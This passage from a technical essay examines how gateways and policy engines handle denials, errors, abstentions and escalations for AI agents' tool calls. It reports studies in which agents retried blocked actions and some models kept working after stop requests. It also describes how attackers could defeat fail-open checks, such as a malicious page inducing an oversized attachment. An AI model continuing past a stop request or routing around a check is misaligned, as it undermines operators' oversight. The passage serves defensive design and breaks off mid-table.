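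Another problem with the `isError` form is that the protocol describes these results as feedback that lets a model correct itself and retry with different arguments. It lists "business logic errors" among them, which is probably the closest category to a policy refusal. The protocol's developers deliberately moved invalid inputs into this form, reasoning in Model Context Protocol's *1303 input validation errors as tool execution errors* that a model that can see the error can finish the task without human help. That is sensible for a wrongly formatted date, but if "recipient not allowed" arrives in the same form, the model may treat it as another faulty argument and keep trying.

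### What agents do after a refusal

Sankar and colleagues measured how much the wording of a refusal matters. They ran five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 simulated customer-service tasks for shops, airlines and telecom companies. In one condition, an agent whose call was refused received only a notice that the call had not run. In the other, it also received the rule it had broken and a hint about how to meet it, such as asking the customer to confirm.

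When refusals gave no reason, the agents made 983 blocked calls for 620 different actions, about 1.6 attempts per action. When refusals gave reasons, they made 719 blocked calls for 526 actions, about 1.4 per action. About 5% of the blocked calls failed for technical reasons rather than policy ones. The share of refused actions that the agents later completed properly, after meeting the missing condition, rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Overall task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Giving reasons therefore reduced pointless retries, but most refused actions were still never completed, which is the right outcome for prohibited actions.

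Lian and colleagues tested whether agents can tell a denial from a malfunction by presenting the same failure as one or the other to nine models in 43 scenarios. The models largely could, but they became less reliable when troubleshooting advice appeared beside the denial. In the main test, the models were told plainly that the host's policy had denied the call, so the result may not carry over to a vague error message.

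A malfunction can also lead to a genuine deny. In a case from *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into checks on tool calls, a customer confirmed a flight booking, but the booking call failed because of a data-format error. The agent retried without telling the customer. The check blocked the second call because the policy requires a confirmation immediately before each booking, and the first attempt had used up the customer's confirmation. The agent then told the customer that an automated policy check had blocked the booking, and transferred the case to a human agent, including the name of the rule. The agent reported the block honestly, but asking the customer to confirm again would probably have been enough.

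In both experiments and in the booking case, software outside the model stopped the refused call. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, instead studied refusals that were only requests. Agents had a harmless task on a server that accepted their login but displayed a notice prohibiting automated access. When shown the notice, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always withdrew, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash withdrew in 55% to 75% of runs. An open-weight Llama model mostly failed to engage with the notice.

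Requests to stop in the middle of a task worked less well. The two OpenAI models continued in all 40 runs. They never acknowledged the request when it appeared in a tool's output, and they acknowledged it every time but still continued when it appeared as a message in the conversation. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of runs. When Munirathinam had the surrounding software end the run as soon as the signal appeared, all 120 runs stopped. These models are old, and newer ones may comply more often. Still, a company that must enforce a deny has little reason to rely on the model to comply when ordinary software can enforce it.

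### When the model itself refuses

A model can also decline a task on its own, because of its training or because something in the request looks wrong. The user may see the same message, such as "I can't send that email," whether the model refused or a policy denied the action. But a policy's deny comes from a decision point that evaluated written rules, and an administrator can look up the rule and change it. The model's refusal is text it generated, and its stated reason may not be the real one.

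*SudoBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect the permissions of the person they are working for, includes an audit of 500 refusals that had counted as correct. Another model read an extract of at most 250 characters from each refusal and judged its grounds. In 71.8% of cases, the refusal cited the authorization information, such as a missing permission or a user who had not logged in. Another 10% gave an unrelated reason, such as a claim that a file did not exist, and 18.2% were ambiguous. Some of the ambiguity may come from the shortness of the extracts.

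An operator who counts every "I can't" as a policy deny would therefore attribute some of the model's own refusals to the policy. The gateway's log can help distinguish the two. If the model never calls the email tool, the policy engine has nothing to evaluate and the log contains no verdict. The same request might produce a tool call on the next run, and only then would the operator learn whether the policy allows the email.

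## Errors and checks that do not finish

A check that ends in an error produces no result. When the policy engine in the email example times out, the gateway has to act without a result showing whether the company's rules permit the recipient.

### How a check fails

Checks fail in five main ways:

- Timeout: the policy engine does not answer in the time the gateway allows. It may still finish a second later and log "deny" for an email that has already gone.
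- Unreachable service: the request never gets to the policy engine, for instance because the server is down.
- Malformed input: the request arrives, but a field is missing or has the wrong type, such as a list of recipients where the engine expects one.
- A failing rule: the request is fine, but a rule tries to compare a number with a piece of text, or contains an invalid search pattern.
- Unreadable reply: the policy engine answers, but the gateway cannot interpret the answer. A proxy between them may have replaced it with a web page, or a newer version of the engine may use a value the gateway doesn't know.

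When the gateway cannot read the policy engine's reply, the engine's log can still show a completed evaluation with a clear verdict. The check failed for the gateway because it never received that verdict.

### Fail closed and fail open

A gateway that fails closed blocks any action whose check did not complete. A gateway that fails open lets the action through.

In April, Microsoft (2026) announced its Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source set of tools for controlling agents. Microsoft chose to make the toolkit's policy engine fail closed, and its *ADR 0013* (2026), a short record of that design decision, gives two main reasons. First, an attacker who can cause errors, for example by sending malformed fields or exhausting the server's resources, could get past every rule in a system that fails open. In the email example, a malicious web page might cause the agent to attach a file so large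 that the scanner times out. Second, people notice blocked actions and fix the cause quickly, while errors that let actions through may go undetected.

Blocking can also cause problems. Microsoft accepts that a faulty rule or a misconfigured service will stop legitimate actions until someone repairs it. Blocking can also interrupt an agent halfway through a task. If the agent has charged a customer's card and the check on its next call fails, the customer has paid for an order that nobody recorded. An agent that maintains servers may need permission to restart the policy engine, which it can't get while the engine is down. Assay, a small open-source policy checker, supports both modes, and one reason given in its source code for letting actions through is that other layers of defence are present.

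The formula for setting the blocking threshold on guardrail scores gives some support to failing open. With a leak 19 times as bad as a wrongly blocked email, the threshold was 0.05. When the check returns no result, the best available estimate of the probability that a file is harmful is the share of similar files that turn out to be harmful. If that share is 1%, it is below the threshold, and sending the email does less harm on average than blocking it. But the estimate assumes that checks fail at random. If an attacker caused the failure, the probability could be close to 1, and the gateway usually cannot detect whether one did.

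Some tools instead require human approval when a check can't be completed. In AI Agent Assembly, a small project, a company can write a condition under which an action needs human approval. According to the project's *Policy YAML Reference*, the engine returns `true` if it can't evaluate the condition, so the action waits for approval. It also returns `true` when the condition is met, so the approver needs some other sign that the evaluation failed.

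### How many actions a failed check affects

Suppose a company's agents propose 100,000 actions a day and every action has to pass three checks. Each check is available 99.9% of the time, and the checks fail independently. The probability that all three complete is

0.999³ ≈ 0.997.

For the remaining 0.3% of actions, or about 300 a day, at least one check does not finish. A gateway that fails closed stops all 300, including the many that would have passed. A gateway that fails open lets through every one that the other checks don't stop. If the failed check would have refused 1% of the 300, those three actions go ahead each day unless another check stops them. Two checks fail on the same action only about once every three days, so almost every affected action still gets two completed checks.

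These are averages, and real failures come in clusters. A service that is available 99.9% of the time can be down for 8.8 hours a year. If all of that falls in one outage, about 36,500 actions arrive while the check is unavailable, and a team that can review 300 held actions a day would need four months to clear them. Retrying may fix a dropped connection, but it won't help much in an outage this long.

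The figure of about 300 affected actions a day assumes that the three checks fail independently. If they run in the same data centre and always fail together, failures affect only about 100 actions a day, but a gateway that fails open lets those 100 through with no check at all.

### Two readings of Microsoft's Agent OS draft

Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026) is a draft specification dated May 16 for the policy engine in the Agent Governance Toolkit. It applies to versions of the engine in five programming languages, so differences between them should be small. However, two of the draft's requirements on errors conflict.

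The engine first checks the company's own rules, which are stored in text files, in order of priority. The first rule that matches determines the verdict. If none matches, the engine consults external policy engines, called backends, such as Open Policy Agent (OPA) or Cedar. If no backend produces a result, the engine applies a default action. This action is "allow" unless the company changes it (Section 3.2), and it must be "allow" when no policy file is loaded (Section 7.3).

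Section 14.3 requires the engine to skip any backend that returns an error, and to apply the default action if every backend returns one. Section 16.1 requires the engine to deny an action when it can't determine whether the action is permitted, and lists "errors communicating with external backends" among the cases. Under Section 20.1, a conforming engine must both support the procedure in Section 14.3 and fail closed on all evaluation errors.

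Suppose the company keeps its rule against outside email in OPA, has no matching rule in its text files and has left the default unchanged. The OPA server times out.

| Step | Engine built to Section 14.3 | Engine built to Section 16.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Check the text files | No match | No match |
| Ask OPA | Timeout, so skip OPA | Timeout, so stop and deny |
| Apply the default action | Allow | Never gets this far |
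| Result | Email goes out | Email stays in |

Each developer could point to a mandatory requirement in the same document. The company would find out which requirement its engine follows only by testing the engine or during an outage.

The two sections could be reconciled if the verdict depends on how the error reaches the engine. Section 16.1 begins with "unhandled" exceptions, which interrupt a program unless some code catches them. Section 14.3 deals with errors that a backend catches and returns in an ordinary reply. On this reading, a timeout leads to a deny if the backend raises an exception and possibly to an allow if it returns an error message. A company choosing a backend is unlikely to know which it does.

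Under this reading, the fail-closed rule would also rarely apply. Microsoft's *Tutorial 08 — OPA/Rego & Cedar Policy Backends* explains that the toolkit's own backends report timeouts, invalid policies and unreachable servers in an `error` field instead of raising an exception. These are probably the most common backend failures, and all of them could result in "allow".

The conflict seems to come from two separate design decisions. ADR 0013, accepted on April 10, lists a backend timeout among the errors that must result in a deny, and allows no setting to change this. Microsoft's *ADR 0015* (2026), accepted on May 16, was about making different backends work through one interface. The first backend to return a result without an error determines the verdict, and the defaults come last. ADR 0015 doesn't mention ADR 0013.

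An engine built to Section 14.3 also returns no warning to the receiver. The final decision has fields for whether the action is allowed, the matching rule, the action taken, a reason and an audit entry, but none for errors. After the OPA timeout, it would contain "allow" and no matching rule, the same as the decision for an action that no rule covers. Microsoft requires an audit entry marked `error: true` when the engine fails closed, but not when it skips a backend.

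### Why changing the default is only a partial fix

A company can set the default action to "deny", which would block the email in the example above under both readings. Many companies may not do this. The default is "allow" in both the sample policy in *MAF governance with AGT*, a walkthrough of a project built on the toolkit, and a worked example in Microsoft's draft.

A stricter default also doesn't help when a second backend answers. Microsoft's tutorial gives an example production setup with a remote OPA server, a three-second timeout and Cedar as the next backend. The tutorial's sample OPA policies refuse anything they don't explicitly allow, so with policies like these a working OPA server answers every request and the engine never reaches Cedar. When OPA times out, Cedar's answer becomes the verdict and the default never applies. An email that OPA would have refused may go out because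 Cedar permits it.

Some faults never produce an error. The draft requires a condition to count as false when the field it refers to is missing. If a request omits the recipient's domain, a rule that denies email "if the recipient's domain is not ours" therefore doesn't match, and the engine moves on to the backends and the default.

The draft leaves a similar gap for policies stored in folders. If an action's file path lies outside the configured folder, the engine must not load policies from that path and must use an empty set instead. This prevents an attacker from supplying their own policies, but the draft does not specify a default action for the empty set. A developer who applied the draft's rule for an engine with no policy file loaded would allow the action.

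The toolkit's backends can also switch to a weaker engine without reporting an error. If the full OPA or Cedar software isn't installed, they use a built-in evaluator that handles only common patterns. Microsoft recommends this evaluator for development and testing, but the Cedar part of the production example also uses it as a last resort. The reply lists the backend as "cedar" either way and has no separate field for which evaluator ran. This switch is harder to detect than a timeout because the check finishes.

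### Whether later versions resolve the conflict

Microsoft's *Releases* lists no change to the treatment of backend errors up to version 4.1.0, released on June 9, 2026. The policy layer planned for version 5.0 resolves the conflict. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* assigns one policy to each checkpoint, so there is no series of backends to skip. Every runtime failure returns "deny" with a reason that begins with `runtime_error:`. Policies aren't allowed to use that prefix, so the receiver can distinguish a failed check from a refusal.

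Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* describes the new layer as a public preview whose details may change, and the Python package in Microsoft's *agt-policies* is an alpha release. A company that uses version 4 can test how its engine handles an unavailable backend by disconnecting one in a test environment and proposing an action that only that backend would refuse.

### Cedar ignores a rule that fails

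Cedar evaluates each rule separately and allows an action if at least one permit rule is true and no forbid rule is true. If a rule causes an error, Cedar ignores that rule and decides using the others.

When Cedar ignores a rule that causes an error, the result can only become stricter if the rule is a permit, because there is one fewer reason to allow the action, and can only become looser if it is a forbid. Suppose one rule permits account managers to send email and another forbids email to recipients with a risk score above 3. If an account manager emails a new recipient who has no score, the second rule causes an error, so Cedar ignores it and returns "allow".

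In a large company, many teams may add rules to the same system. Skipping a faulty rule prevents an error in one team's rule from denying everybody's requests, which could happen if any error led to a deny. According to a comment in the Cedar source code (version 4.11.0), the developers debated other ways of handling errors, but skipping is the only one available. LeanGuard instead denies the call when an error occurs.

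Cedar returns a list of errors with its decision, so the receiver can notice them. One Cloud Please, a cloud computing blog, suggests that developers consider overriding an "allow" when that list isn't empty. This seems a sensible precaution for an irreversible action, though it brings back the risk that one faulty rule blocks everyone.

Developers can prevent many of these errors by giving Cedar a schema, a description of the data that requests should contain. Cedar's validator then finds rules that use an optional field without first checking that it exists. Ordinary testing can miss these mistakes because Cedar evaluates only as much of a condition as it needs. In "the recipient is a supplier or the risk score is above 3", for example, Cedar skips the score if the recipient is a supplier, so a missing score causes an error only for other recipients.

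Cedar's error list can be lost when another product passes on the decision. In Microsoft's toolkit, for example, the final decision has no field for it. ADR 0015 acknowledges that converting replies to a common format may lose backend-specific details unless the developer stores them in the audit entry.

### Whether the receiver can tell that no check took place

Products outside the agent field have dealt with failed checks for years. Envoy, a proxy that forwards network traffic, can have an external service authorize each request. Kubernetes, which runs software across many servers, can call external services called admission webhooks before it creates or changes anything. Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for managing infrastructure, can check planned changes against a company's policies.

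Azure OpenAI filters the text its models receive and produce, and LiteLLM can call an outside guardrail before it forwards a request. Fabric runs policies on agents' work.

| Tool | What happens when a check fails | Can the receiver tell? |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Ignores the faulty rule | Yes, from the list of errors |
| Azure OpenAI | Returns the model's answer unfiltered | Yes, from an error entry in the filter results |
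| LiteLLM | Blocks or continues, depending on its fallback setting | Not from a normal model answer alone |
| Envoy | Blocks by default; can let the request through | Not from the default status code; a header can mark requests it lets through |
| Kubernetes | Blocks by default; can ignore the failure | Yes if it blocks, from the error message; no if it ignores the failure |
| Terraform | Records the policy as errored | Yes, from a separate count |
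| Fabric | Marks the run as failed if a policy crashes | Yes for a crash; a missing policy program appears as a block |

Azure OpenAI fails open. If its content filter is down or too slow, the request still succeeds with HTTP status 200, and the filter results contain an error instead of the usual ratings. An application that checks only for harmful categories will find none and may treat the unfiltered text as safe.

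When an authorization check doesn't complete, Envoy by default returns HTTP 403, which is also the usual code for a refusal. A client that gets a 403 therefore can't tell whether it lacks permission or the authorization service is down. If the operator configures Envoy to fail open, letting requests through when the check fails, Envoy can add a header to the forwarded request to report the failure. The service behind the proxy can then refuse sensitive operations and serve the rest, but the client doesn't see the header.

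In Kubernetes, the operator sets each webhook's failure policy to `Fail` or `Ignore`. Under `Fail`, the error message distinguishes a failed call from a denial by the webhook. Under `Ignore`, the client gets an ordinary success. Setting the policy per webhook lets an operator fail closed for a security check and fail open for one that only adds labels, but a successful reply doesn't show which policy was set.

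Terraform's format is easier for software to use. According to HashiCorp's *Policy evaluations API reference*, the result has separate counts for policies that passed, failed and errored. A program can retry the errored ones and report the failed ones to the engineer without interpreting a message.

Fabric distinguishes some failures from refusals, but not all. According to Fabric's *Policy enforcement*, a run gets a "failed" status when the program that evaluates a policy crashes. If the program was never registered, the result is "block", the same as for a real refusal. The accompanying evidence then contains `code.registered: false`, so a receiver that checks this field can tell the two apart.

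Some agent tools fail closed, denying the action when a check hits an error, but explain the error only in free text. The *Fail-closed behavior guide* describes a small library that converts any unsuccessful reply from its gateway into "deny", with a reason such as "Gateway error" followed by the status code. Microsoft's draft for an MCP gateway requires every component to deny on error, but a check on a tool call returns only true or false and a written reason.

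Written reasons are enough for a person reading the log, but software has to search them for particular words, and a small change in wording can break the search. Microsoft's *Additive policy check contract* reports that programs could not reliably classify denials from the company's own toolkit without matching parts of English sentences, and adds a fixed set of categories for them. A separate category for failed checks would let the gateway retry the policy engine before it interrupts an employee or tells the agent that the company has refused the email.

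## Abstention when no rule applies or a check cannot tell

A check can also run without fault and still give no answer. Suppose the policy engine in the email example replies at once, but its rules cover only payments and file deletion, so they neither permit nor forbid the email. The engine abstains, and the gateway still has to send the email or hold it back.

### Three reasons to abstain

A check may abstain because no rule covers the action, because a fact it needs is missing, or because a classifier's score is too close to the threshold to decide. The table compares these cases with a deny verdict and an error.

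| What happens to the email | Verdict | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| A rule forbids this recipient | Deny | A new rule or an exception |
| No rule mentions email | Abstain: no rule | The policy owner writes one |
| A rule forbids external recipients, but nobody has recorded whether this one is external | Abstain: missing fact | Someone records it and the gateway asks again |
| The guardrail puts the chance that the attachment must not leave the company at 30% | Abstain: uncertain score | A person or a more accurate check examines the file |
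| The policy engine times out | Error | The gateway retries |

Retrying helps to tell an error from an abstention. An identical request may succeed once a server recovers, but a policy engine that abstained will abstain again until the rules or facts change. Missing facts are harder to classify, because an error can also cause them. If the customer directory has no entry for the recipient, the engine abstains. If the directory has an entry but is offline, the failed lookup is an error. The engine may receive the same empty field in both cases.

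When no rule covers an action, an engine can either deny it by default or abstain and leave the decision to the receiver. The difference matters when a company runs several engines. If the gateway consults a payments engine about every action, and that engine denies whatever its rules don't mention, its denials will block every email.

### XACML's four decisions

XACML, the access-control standard, has separate decisions for silence and failure. In its 2002 committee specification, OASIS defines the four decisions as follows:

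- Permit: the agent may have the access it requested.
- Deny: it may not.
- NotApplicable: the decision point has no policy that applies to the request.
- Indeterminate: the decision point is unable to evaluate the request, for example because of a missing attribute (a fact about the user, action or resource), a network error or a syntax error.

In XACML, an email that no rule covers gets NotApplicable. A missing fact can lead to either NotApplicable or Indeterminate, depending on whether the rule's author marked it as mandatory. XACML has no separate decision for an uncertain classifier score because it evaluates rules, not probabilities.

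Each XACML rule has a target (the requests it concerns), a condition and an effect. Suppose a company's only rule has the email tool as its target, "the recipient is external" as its condition and Deny as its effect. Under OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), the rule produces these results:

| Request | Target | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
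| Email to a customer outside the company | Match | True | Deny |
| Email to a colleague | Match | False | NotApplicable |
| New calendar entry | No match | Irrelevant | NotApplicable |
| Email to a recipient whose mandatory "external" mark is missing | Match | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |

The email to a colleague and the calendar entry both get NotApplicable, although the rule tested the email and has nothing to do with calendars. A receiver that gets this result therefore can't tell whether the policy's author ever considered that type of action.

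For the recipient with no mark, the engine's internal result is Indeterminate{D}, which means that the rule could have produced Deny but not Permit. Two other values cover rules that could only have produced Permit and policies that could have produced either. The engine uses these values when it combines rules, but OASIS requires it to send the enforcement point a plain Indeterminate.

A status code can partly make up for this. The engine may return the code `missing-attribute` with a list of the facts it needs. The gateway can then look up the recipient, add the mark and resubmit the request. The engine must not list a fact that the gateway has already supplied, so the exchange can't go on forever. But the code is optional, and the engine may withhold the list to avoid revealing what the policy tests. Without the code, a gateway can't distinguish a missing mark from a fault inside the engine.

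### Who decides what silence means

The XACML committee first let local administrators decide what happened when no rule applied. *Current Formalism*, Polar's February 2002 message to the committee's mailing list, describes a design in which a policy evaluates to True, False or Inapplicable. The decision point then translates the result into Permit, Deny or Indeterminate, using a mapping chosen by its administrator. Polar expected Inapplicable to become Indeterminate in most cases, but an administrator could choose Permit or Deny as the default instead. Two companies with identical rules could therefore have returned opposite verdicts on an email that no rule covered. The gateway would have received an ordinary Permit or Deny, with no sign that it came from a default.

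The 2002 committee specification removed this choice. It made NotApplicable a separate decision, so the verdict showed that no rule applied, and it required every enforcement point to deny access unless it received a valid Permit.

Later versions let the receiver choose instead. After NotApplicable, a deny-biased enforcement point blocks the action and a permit-biased one lets it run. One sentence in version 3.0's security chapter, probably left over from the older rule, still requires an explicit Permit before any access, even though it cites the section that defines permit-biased enforcement points.

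The same chapter explains why it is risky to allow a request when no rule applies. Many web servers do this, but people can write one web address in several ways, and a rule that lists only one spelling will miss the others. The same can happen with email. If a rule forbids messages to `rival.example` and the agent writes to `RIVAL.example`, an exact text comparison finds no match, even though the message would reach the same company. No rule applies, so a permit-biased gateway sends the message. OASIS considers this default potentially safe only in a closed environment where every application uses exactly the syntax used in the policies. Agents rarely meet that condition because they write their own tool arguments.

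A missing fact can also disable a prohibition, as in Cedar, and sometimes the person subject to the prohibition can hide that fact. OASIS gives the example of a policy that grants access unless the person is a credit risk, but that person can use privacy controls to hide their credit record.

OASIS recommends a catch-all policy that denies every request no other policy covers. This handles the misspelled address, but the gateway can no longer distinguish prohibited actions from those nobody considered. It also makes the payments engine block every email again. A company could avoid both problems by keeping NotApplicable in the verdict and having the gateway block an action when no engine permits it. OASIS's draft of version 4.0 keeps the same four decisions.

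### How other engines express silence

Open Policy Agent (OPA) has no fixed list of decisions. A caller asks for the value of a named rule, and if nothing gives that rule a value, the result is undefined. In an example from OPA's *REST API Reference*, the rule `allow_request` is true when a flag in the request is true. When the flag is false, the caller gets HTTP status 200 (success) and an empty object, `{}`, with no `result` field. OPA's webhook interface instead returns status 404 (not found) for an undefined result.

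An empty reply can also hide a mistake. In *Warn when input attributes is missing in /v1/data body*, anderseknert (2022) proposed adding a warning because new users sometimes forget to wrap their data in a field called `input`. OPA then evaluated the policy without any data and usually returned the same empty reply. Errors in OPA's built-in functions can also lead to an empty reply, because by default they don't stop the evaluation. A caller can ask OPA to treat them as fatal and return an error.

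In June 2025 a developer, Robinyo, reported a case in which Apache APISIX, a gateway for web traffic, misread a missing result from OPA. APISIX had asked OPA whether to let a request through, and OPA replied with status 200 and a decision identifier but no result. APISIX logged an invalid decision format and returned status 503, which normally means that a service is unavailable. Judging by the logs, the result was missing because the policy's package was called `organisation` and the gateway had asked for `organization`. Blocking the request was the safer outcome, and a gateway that blocked only on `false` would have let it through. But the status code suggested an outage when both servers were working.

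Policy authors can prevent many undefined results by setting the default to `false`. Open Policy Agent's *Rego Keyword Examples* recommends this when a policy should deny by default. In its example, the request lists "admin" among the user's roles, but the rule looks for a separate field called `admin`, so the result is `false`. The caller gets the same result whether the data is in the wrong format or the user lacks permission. A default also doesn't help when a package name is misspelled. Robinyo's sample policy already had a default, but the gateway's query apparently never reached it.

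Some products let the caller distinguish a false result from no result. Kestra's *OPA (Open Policy Agent) Evaluate* documents a workflow step that has a separate true-or-false field for whether OPA returned a result. Sentinel, HashiCorp's policy language, treats a policy as false if its main rule is undefined, but according to HashiCorp's *Language*, the program that runs the policy can still find out that an undefined value was the cause. By default, the rules engine described in Decisions' *Missing Result on Rules* (2025) treats missing input as an empty value and returns true or false as usual, but customers can switch on a third outcome for missing input.

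Cedar has only two decisions, so an email that no rule permits gets the same "deny" as a prohibited one. The reply also lists the rules that determined the decision, including any forbid rule that blocked the email. The list is empty if the email was denied only because no rule permitted it. An adapter can distinguish the two cases by reading this list together with the list of errors, but the distinction is lost if it forwards only the decision.

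Spring Security, a library that controls access in Java applications, lets a check abstain explicitly. According to Spring's *Authorization Architecture*, an authorization manager returns a positive decision, a negative decision, or `null` if it abstains. Most programs don't need to read the result, because the `verify` method raises an exception if the decision is negative. It raises none for an abstention, so the program continues.

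Spring's older design had the opposite default. Several voters each granted, denied or abstained, and if all of them abstained, the library denied access unless the developer had changed a setting, according to Spring's *AbstractAccessDecisionManager*. Spring publishes sample code for using an old voter in the new design, and it converts an abstention into `null`. If a developer moves a single voter this way and relies on `verify`, the voter's abstentions allow access instead of blocking it, even though the voter itself hasn't changed. Spring's own components have also handled abstentions inconsistently. One component did not treat an abstention as permission, and was fixed after a bug report by marcusdacoregio (2022), *AuthorizationManagerWebInvocationPrivilegeEvaluator should grant access when AuthorizationManager abstains*.

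### When a classifier is unsure

A classifier always produces a score, so it can abstain only if someone decides which scores are too uncertain to use. Statisticians call leaving a case unclassified the reject option, and it requires two thresholds. The email goes out if its score is below the lower threshold, the gateway blocks it if the score is above the upper one, and the guardrail abstains if the score is in between.

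The thresholds follow from the same costs as the single threshold for blocking, with one addition. Let *p* again be the probability that the file must not leave the company, *M* the cost of sending such a file and *F* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Let *R* be the cost of settling an uncertain case some other way, such as asking a person. Abstaining is cheaper than sending when *R* < *p* × *M*, and cheaper than blocking when *R* < (1 − *p*) × *F*. The guardrail should therefore abstain when

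*R* / *M* < *p* < 1 − *R* / *F*.

Suppose a leak costs $1,900, a wrongly blocked email costs $100 and settling an uncertain case costs $19. The lower threshold is 19 / 1,900 = 0.01 and the upper one is 1 − 19 / 100 = 0.81. Without the option to abstain, the best single threshold would be 0.05. If settling a case cost $95 or more, no score would justify abstaining, so the single threshold would be best.

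Suppose the guardrail scans 1,000 files. It gives 900 of them a score of 0.002, 80 a score of 0.10 and 20 a score of 0.95. With a single threshold of 0.05, the gateway blocks the 80 files in the middle group. If the scores are accurate, 72 of those files are harmless, and blocking them costs $7,200. With a reject option, the guardrail abstains on the 80 files, and settling them costs $1,520. The other 920 files are treated the same either way. The saving of $5,680 assumes that whoever settles the uncertain cases makes no mistakes. If they do make mistakes, *R* has to include the expected cost of those mistakes.

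A forced yes or no hides these differences from the gateway. Files with scores of 0.10 and 0.95 both come back as "block", although the first is probably harmless. Files with scores of 0.002 and 0.04 both come back as clean, but the expected loss from sending them is $3.80 for the first and $76 for the second, so paying $19 to settle the question would be well worth it for the second file.

Even so, the replies from Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, Azure AI Content Safety and Google's Model Armor have no value that means "uncertain", probably for practical reasons. A chatbot has to show or withhold each answer within moments, and an "uncertain" verdict is useful only to customers who have somewhere to send the undecided cases. The two thresholds also depend on three costs that the vendor doesn't know. And if a customer compares products by counting right and wrong verdicts, a guardrail that abstains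 gets no credit for the mistakes it avoided.

Developers can build a reject option themselves when the guardrail returns a score. The confidence scores for personal data in AWS's newer call could be a starting point, but a developer would first have to check them against real files. If only half of the files that score 0.9 contain personal data, thresholds calculated from the formula will be wrong. Severity scores are unsuitable because they aren't probabilities.

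A reject option also can't catch cases where the classifier is confidently wrong. If the attachment is a scanned page whose text the guardrail can't read, the guardrail may find no personal data and return a score of 0.002. That is below the lower threshold, so the email goes out. The guardrail should have abstained because it lacked the text, but the gateway could detect this only from a separate field showing how much of the file the guardrail could read.

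## Warn, modify and ask a person

If the guardrail is unsure about the customer's file, the company could remove the personal data and send the rest, or ask a manager. Some tools can return such an instruction as a verdict, but a gateway that can only allow or block calls can't carry it out. The gateway has to be able to swap the attachment for a cleaned copy, or hold the email until the manager answers.

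### What each verdict requires of the gateway

| Verdict | In the email example | What the gateway must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | Send the email, but tell the user that the recipient is new | Get a message to someone who can use it |
| Audit-only | Record that a rule would have blocked the email, and send it | Log a verdict without acting on it |
| Transform | Send the file without the home address | Use the new content in place of the original |
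| Escalate | Hold the email until a manager decides | Suspend the call, reach the manager and act on the reply |
| Defer | Hold the email until the customer directory is back online | Store the call, watch for the condition and resume |
| Obligation | Send the email, but encrypt the attachment first | Carry out the duty, or refuse the action |

An obligation always accompanies another verdict, usually an allow.

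The five-plane architecture proposed by Tallam has six verdicts that interrupt an agent, called interruption primitives:

- Pause suspends the agent until a condition holds or an optional time limit runs out.
- Escalate passes the decision to a person, an agent with more authority or an outside workflow.
- Narrow lets the agent continue with fewer permissions, for example the right to write to one address only. Every layer that enforces permissions has to learn of the change while the agent is running.
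- Modify rewrites the proposed action, and the agent continues as if the new version had been its own.
- Defer holds the action until a condition is met, with a fixed deadline.
- Rollback returns the agent to an earlier checkpoint and reverses what it has done since, where that is possible.

When time runs out, a paused agent resumes, but a deferred action is evaluated again. A gateway that treated both verdicts as "wait, then continue" could send an email even though the condition for sending it was never met.

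Rollback can't unsend the email, so Tallam requires a policy to authorize irreversible actions explicitly. Tallam also argues that the six primitives cover every intervention a working system needs, although none of them lets an action run unchanged with a warning. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification has transform and escalate verdicts too.

### An "ask" with nobody to answer it

Many products call the escalate verdict "ask". When a Claude Code hook returns "ask" in a terminal session, the user normally sees a prompt. The same hook may also run in a scheduled job at night, when nobody is there to answer.

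According to Anthropic, when a call needs permission in an unattended run, Claude Code waits if the developer has connected a program that can answer permission requests, and otherwise denies the call. Developers can also switch prompts off, in which case Claude Code denies any call that would have needed one, unless a hook approves it. After such a denial, the model is told that nobody can approve the request and that it should not retry.

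Other agents handle the same situation differently. *PermissionRequest Hooks as a Programmatic Policy Engine* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that in unattended runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, an action that needs new approval fails, and the workflow that started the agent receives an error. caliban's *Headless & Audit* describes an open-source agent that turns "ask" into a deny when there is no terminal. The agent's `--auto-allow` option turns every "ask" into an allow instead.

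GitHub's *Hooks reference* covers a cloud agent that starts with all tool permissions granted and never shows a permission dialog. An earlier version of the instructions, *Hooks configuration*, listed "ask" as a valid value but noted that only "deny" had any effect. A hook that returned "ask" would have followed the documented format without pausing or blocking any action.

Denying is the safest of these fallbacks, and Microsoft's draft for its policy engine also treats a required approval as a deny. But the agent may then give up too early, because it receives a "no" instead of "not without approval". Allowing is worse, because the hook returned "ask" to avoid approving the call by itself. Claude Code has one such case even when a user is present. In its auto mode, where a classifier reviews most actions instead of the user, an "ask" about the call that delivers a subagent's report produces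 no prompt. Anthropic advises hook authors to return "deny" if they want to stop that call.

"Defer" is even harder to carry from one product to another. Claude Code acts on it only in unattended runs, and only when the model makes a single tool call in that turn. In an interactive session, it logs a warning and ignores the hook's result. In an issue for Hikari Desktop, a program that works with Claude Code, nhcarrigan took the new value to mean "let the normal permission system decide", which would make it an abstention. That reading is correct when the model makes several calls at once, but not in the case "defer" was designed for. Snowflake's agent toolkit uses the same field name, `permissionDecision`, but lists only "allow", "deny" and "ask", so a hook copied from Claude Code could return a value that the toolkit doesn't define.

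### When another tool rewrites the content

As with Bedrock's masked text, a transform verdict only works if the receiver uses the new content. RTK, a tool that rewrites agents' shell commands, has a Codex hook that could return "allow" together with a rewritten command. In May 2026, a reviewer of the RTK code warned that some versions of Codex might silently ignore the rewritten command. Another contributor took a safer approach by having the hook deny the original command and suggest that the agent run the new one.

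A hook that returns only the changed fields can also make a call fail, because Claude Code replaces the call's entire input with whatever the hook returns. For example, a redactor that returned only an email's cleaned attachment would remove the recipient and body, and the email tool would probably reject the call.

The order of the checks matters even when the gateway applies every change correctly, because a verdict covers only the version of the content that the check received. If another tool rewrites the content afterwards, the verdict does not cover the new version.

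Suppose the company has two rules for emails to outside addresses. The attached file must not contain personal data, and the recipient must not be on the customer's list of blocked contacts, which the file includes. The agent tries to send the file to the customer's new accountant, and later to a former accountant whom the customer has blocked. A redactor removes personal data, and the policy engine checks both rules.

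| Order | New accountant | Former accountant |
|---|---|---|
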